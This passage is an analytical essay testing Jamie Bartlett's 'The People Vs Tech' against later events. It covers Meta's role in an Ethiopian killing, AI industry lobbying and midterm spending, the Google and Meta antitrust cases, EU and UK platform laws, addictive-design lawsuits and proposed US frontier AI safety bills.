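*Rest of World*, the seventh episode of the BBC Radio 4 series, covers the killing of an Ethiopian chemistry professor. In 2021 people on Facebook slandered him and published his personal details, and he was then shot dead outside his home. His son, Abrham Meareg Amare, says he reported the posts several times and that they stayed up until eight days after the killing. He believes Meta, Facebook's owner, is partly responsible for the death, and in December 2022 he became the lead complainant in a $2 billion lawsuit against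 the company. According to Podchaser's episode notes, Frances Haugen, who leaked Meta's internal documents, told Bartlett she did so because of grave concerns about how the company operates in the Global South.

Meta had this power because it controlled what stayed online, whether or not it changed anyone's beliefs, and a delay of a few days may have mattered a great deal. Meta was also harder to hold democratically accountable in this case than Uber was in London. A public authority there could threaten to stop Uber trading in the city when it endangered Londoners, while Abrham could only report the posts to an American company and, after his father's death, go to court.

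### Public hostility and the AI companies' money

In his last episode, Bartlett describes talk of repealing Section 230 and politicians on both left and right who wanted to rein in the platforms. This is hard to reconcile with his theory of hegemony. Ball had noticed the problem by May 2018, when he wrote that the backlash, now known as the techlash, had slightly overtaken the book. Bartlett later warned that the backlash could go too far.

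Public doubts about technology now extend to artificial intelligence. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. People who had absorbed the Californian Ideology would presumably have put innovation first.

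But someone can dislike a future and still think it is coming. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who was afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could "just see" them running up and down the interstate around the clock. People who say that AI is moving too fast may or may not be able to imagine refusing it. The poll is therefore stronger evidence against Bartlett's claim about the glamour of technology companies than against his claim about what people can imagine.

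His prediction about lobbying is easier to check, and so far the companies have not stopped lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech firm (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). By itself, this spending is weak evidence that they needed to lobby, because companies this large might keep their lobbyists even if they achieved very little.

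Election spending is more telling because it was much larger. AI developers and wealthy individuals in the industry gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

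Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally.

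After the primaries, the networks became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Most Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, although the Democrats won control of Congress that night and many of those candidates would probably have lost anyway. Ballot measures are a cleaner test because people voted on the industry directly. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

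Political spending may still work in less visible ways. A politician in a safe seat does not need a super PAC's help to win, but may remember who offered it when a bill comes to a vote. Ball allowed for this when he wrote that "under-the-radar lobbying" might vindicate Bartlett. Even so, Bartlett's final stage has not arrived, because companies that had reached it would not spend tens of millions of dollars trying to choose their regulators, or fund opposite sides of an argument about regulation.

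### Whether the problem is technology or capitalism

Seidler regretted that the book says so little about capitalism and wanted more on the political framework behind the companies' pursuit of profit. Bartlett partly answers him when he calls tech the latest vehicle for the very rich to buy influence, one that lets them put a "glossy veneer of progress" on familiar behaviour. The Faustian pact he describes is also an argument about capitalism, because investors' demand for growth changes the idealistic inventor's company.

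The midterms gave this answer some support. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Investors like those who supplied the money in Bartlett's pact were now trying to choose the politicians who would regulate their investments. The Campaign Legal Center points out that oil and drug companies had already spent heavily on politics for decades.

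Seidler is still right that something is missing from Bartlett's account, which explains why rich people want political influence but not why the law lets them buy so much of it. The Campaign Legal Center points to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* as part of the explanation in the United States. Since then, corporations and very wealthy people have been a major and growing source of election spending, whatever industry their money came from.

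## Bartlett's proposals and what governments have done since

Bartlett ends *The People Vs Tech* with "20 Ideas to Save Democracy", which range from new laws to habits for individuals. In the five that concern corporate power, he wants governments to reform antitrust law, oversee algorithms, publish records of political targeting, weaken the advertising model and tax robots.

### What he proposed

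Seidler reports that under Bartlett's antitrust proposal, governments would look at a company's power, its data and its control of public space, and then pass policies to limit that power. *The People Vs. Democracy*, Publishers Weekly's review of the American edition, calls the proposal an "overhaul", but Bartlett does not ask for break-ups. Parliaments would have to rewrite the law, and competition authorities and courts would apply it. Google would remain one company but would presumably have less freedom to use its size in politics.

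Bartlett also wants regulators for algorithms, according to Ball. Government inspectors could then examine how a platform decides what each person sees. Facebook once let users tell their friends that they had voted, which may have increased turnout by about 340,000. Bartlett argues that Facebook could swing an election by showing these messages only to one party's supporters. He accepts that this has not happened, but inspectors could check for it.

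Bartlett proposed requiring political parties to publish "every data point, advert and targeting technique" they used in an election. He told Culture Trip that the result would be "the world's longest Excel spreadsheet", and that journalists would have to make sense of it. Publishing this data would make it harder for parties to promise different things to different voters. It would affect the platforms less, because they could still sell the adverts.

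Bartlett looks partly to users to weaken the advertising model. Earthbound Report (2019) lists user-owned browsers and search engines among his ideas, and he told Culture Trip that people could tighten their privacy settings and use services from several companies. If enough people did so, each company would have less data and attention to sell. Network effects make it harder to spread use across several social networks than across several search engines.

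When a company replaces a clerk with software, the government loses the taxes on the clerk's salary. A robot tax would recover some of this revenue, which the government could spend on people who had lost their jobs. It would also limit the shift of income from workers to the owners of capital. But the tax would fall on the company using the software, such as a bank, and could leave the AI company that sells it as powerful as before. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a robot, since spreadsheets have replaced clerks too. The European Parliament rejected such a tax in February 2017, a year before Bartlett's book came out.

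### Prices and political power

American courts judge monopolies mainly by the consumer welfare standard, which is based on a firm's effect on consumers, especially through price, output and quality. Before adopting this standard, they spent half a century following Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court judge who thought a company could be too big to treat its workers and rivals fairly, according to Prospect's *Why it's not as simple as "breaking up big tech"* (2018). From the 1960s Robert Bork and Ward Bowman of Yale Law School argued that Brandeis's approach could hurt consumers because it punished aggressive price cuts and stopped mergers that would have made goods cheaper, and the courts gradually came to agree.

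A free service is hard to assess by price. Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether a single seller could profitably raise its price by 5 per cent, but this test doesn't work for Facebook's users because they pay nothing. A court could instead ask whether Facebook had become worse or more intrusive, but Makridis and Thayer (2024) argue in *The Big Tech Antitrust Paradox* that, in practice, courts treat price as the main sign of harm.

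Makridis and Thayer would keep the standard and count data as a currency. If Facebook demanded twice as much personal information for the same service, they would treat that as a doubling of the price. The comparison is imperfect because a person can tell both Facebook and Google their birthday but can spend the same £10 only once.

Counting data this way would still leave out Bartlett's main complaint, which is about political power. WhatsApp charged many of its users about a dollar a year when Facebook bought it in 2014, and it dropped the fee in 2016, so consumers gained on price alone. A test of political power would cover how many people relied on Facebook's services to talk and get news, whether they had another way to reach one another, and whether the company could cut off a critic or a campaign. The purchase looks much worse by that test, because it put two of the world's main channels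 for conversation under one chief executive.

Legal scholars have taken this idea further than Bartlett. In *The Architecture of Control*, Masoud (2025) writes that Tim Wu of Columbia Law School wants antitrust authorities to consider long-term risks to democracy. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, wants them to consider threats to democratic accountability. Wu, unlike Bartlett, would also break up dominant companies.

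The main objection is that nobody can measure political power consistently. A company can estimate what a merger will do to prices, but it cannot know in advance how much influence a judge will consider too much. Politicians could also use the vagueness to punish companies that annoy them. Prospect mentions a report that Donald Trump had wondered aloud about using competition law to "go after Amazon". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned the Washington Post, which Trump considered hostile. Trump's officials could have cited Bezos's ownership of the newspaper under Bartlett's test, whereas the consumer welfare standard would have required evidence that Amazon harmed consumers.

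This is a serious danger, and Bartlett's references to power, data and public space are too general to prevent it. A legislature could reduce the danger by setting numerical thresholds in advance, as the EU later did.

### The Google search case

In October 2020 the US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over its search engine, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches. It paid Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make it the default search engine on their devices, and most people never change the default. The payments totalled more than $26 billion in 2021, according to Masoud. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*).

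Mehta found that Google could raise the price of its text adverts without worrying about competitors, so he did not need a theory of political power to rule against it. Existing law therefore worked better against a free service than Bartlett's argument suggests, although the government waited almost four years for the ruling.

The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying to be the default search engine. In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests and chose milder remedies, banning exclusive contracts and ordering Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Vaheesan reports that Mehta thought a ban on payments would hurt Apple and the other recipients, and that competition from AI had made Google's monopoly less secure. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, replies that companies as rich as Apple would manage without the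 money.

ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued. By 2025 Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been for decades. He also wanted to stop Google from buying the same position in chatbots that it had bought in search, so his ban on exclusive contracts covers its Gemini app, and AI companies may qualify for the shared search data. These remedies depended on a forecast, and Mehta admitted that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball". ChatGPT's growth supports his forecast. But in January 2026 Apple, Google's most important partner in search, chose Google's Gemini models as the basis for a new version of its assistant, Siri.

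A mild antitrust remedy can still help new competitors. Prospect reports that Microsoft escaped a break-up after its own antitrust case and kept more than 90 per cent of the desktop operating system market for years. But the case made Bill Gates more cautious, and Microsoft quietly dropped a plan to have Internet Explorer redirect users from Google to Microsoft's own search engine. Mehta's order might protect a young AI company in the same way without much weakening Google's position in search.

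Both sides have appealed, and six years after the government sued, Google can still pay to be the default search engine. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state enforcers say Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the finding overturned and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google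 Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Google has also kept its advertising business whole. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that it had forced publishers to use DFP, its tool for selling advertising space, to get access to AdX, the exchange where they could find advertisers. In an opinion released in September 2026, she refused to make Google sell either one and instead ordered changes in its conduct, as Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports. Many of the publishers are newspapers. Vaheesan argues that Google's charges left less money for journalism, and Bartlett's register of political adverts would need journalists with the time to read it.

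### Meta, and the laws in Europe and Britain

The US case against Meta failed. The FTC argued that Facebook had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors, and, as Masoud notes, Mark Zuckerberg had written that "it is better to buy than compete". In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, and that it had not done so, because TikTok and YouTube competed for the same users. Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts. The FTC appealed in January 2026. A court that considered political power might have given less weight to TikTok's success and more to the billions of people who use Meta's services to talk to one another.

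US enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Bartlett also opposed break-ups, but he wanted limits on political power instead, and the judges imposed none.

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and has applied to the first companies since March 2024. A company generally qualifies if it has a European turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Officials do not have to prove that a company raised prices. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals, or combine personal data from different services without users' consent. In April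 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting app developers and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying a subscription and accepting tracking for adverts.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority write separate rules for each powerful company. The authority must first find that the company has entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, which can include the ability to extend its power into other markets. In October 2025 the authority made this finding about Google in search. The decision covered Google's AI summaries but not, for now, its Gemini assistant.

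These two laws come closer than the American cases to the antitrust reform Bartlett wanted. Both allow regulators to limit how a company uses its data and its control over access without breaking it up, though neither uses political power as a test. Many people besides Bartlett were asking for such rules in 2018, so the resemblance does not show that he influenced either law.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their algorithms and other systems create for elections, and to pay for independent audits. Another EU law, which took full effect in October 2025, requires political adverts to show who paid for them and how the sponsor chose the audience. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Their withdrawal reduces the secret targeting that Bartlett feared, but it also deprives small parties of a cheap way to reach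 voters.

### Liability for addictive design

Individual Americans have gone to court without waiting for regulators. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman through addictive product design, a verdict that Project Liberty's *Is this a tipping point?* calls the first of its kind. Section 230 did not protect the companies, because she sued over how they had built their products, not over what users had posted. Albergotti (2026), in *Social media's 'Big Tobacco' moment will bring more unexpected changes*, thinks the verdict showed other lawyers how to get around that protection.

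Later in the year Meta settled with 47 states, according to a report quoted in NextDraft's *Meta Morphosis*. Meta agreed to let teenagers turn off personalised feeds, to stop night-time notifications unless parents allow them, and to limit teenagers to two hours a day on its apps. The two-hour limit affects the advertising model more directly than the antitrust cases have, because it reduces the number of adverts Meta can show teenagers.

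Such lawsuits may also protect the largest companies from competition. Outside the Beltway's *Social Media 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt, who considers Meta a terrible company but fears for small platforms. Meta can afford years of litigation that a newcomer with ten employees probably cannot. The law professor Eric Goldman says in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* that the whole industry faces "existential legal liability" unless it wins broad relief on appeal.

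In April 2026 Bartlett wrote in his newsletter, *How to Survive the Internet*, that social media had finally had its "tobacco moment", and asked in the headline whether AI would be next, according to Reletter's listing. AI may well be next. A chatbot's words come from the company's own model, so Section 230 probably gives its maker less protection than it gives Facebook. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. However, addiction may be harder to prove than it was with Instagram, because someone who talks to a chatbot all day may be using it for work.

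### The frontier AI bills

Members of Congress have concentrated on safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

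None of the measures that Hashim and colleagues describe deals with market power. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duties grew with its revenue and spending, but the harm the bill was meant to prevent was physical (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). It defined a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company could supply AI to every office in America without creating such a risk.

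The bills would still increase democratic accountability. "No industry gets to police itself," Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The MONITOR Act would give the federal government the kind of power TfL had over Uber, but it might also help the largest companies, which can most easily afford the approval process.

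### Bartlett's doubts about the techlash

In *The backlash against big tech is in danger of going too far* (2017), a Spectator article, Bartlett called the techlash a "welcome brake" but thought it was turning into blind rage. If investment dried up and regulation dampened innovation, he wrote, people could lose a medical advance on the scale of penicillin, and the rest of the world would leave them behind. He predicted that people would be smashing machines by 2020, and insisted he was serious.

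In the same article, he compared the public to a "self-hating addict" who attacks the object of the addiction rather than take the blame. By 2026 he was comparing the companies to the tobacco industry. The two views are compatible, since smokers chose to smoke and tobacco companies worked to keep them smoking. But blaming companies leads to lawsuits and regulation rather than the advice about habits that follows from blaming users. In 2018 he told Culture Trip that responsibility lay with citizens "above all", which is odd given his view that a few companies were overpowering democracy.

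Bartlett also wants democracies to stay ahead of Russia and China, but the companies use the same goal to argue against regulation. When Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Because Bartlett opposes break-ups, he can support both large companies and strict limits on them. He does not say how much technical progress he would give up for more accountability, a choice governments face whenever they consider delaying a new model.

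Investment has continued in the United States, where AI companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing since the techlash began. Europe has stricter laws and far fewer leading AI companies, but it was already behind before the Digital Markets Act. China's government fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for anti-competitive conduct in 2021, during a wider crackdown that made Chinese technology shares fall steeply. Alibaba still went on to develop Qwen, the model that Airbnb now uses.
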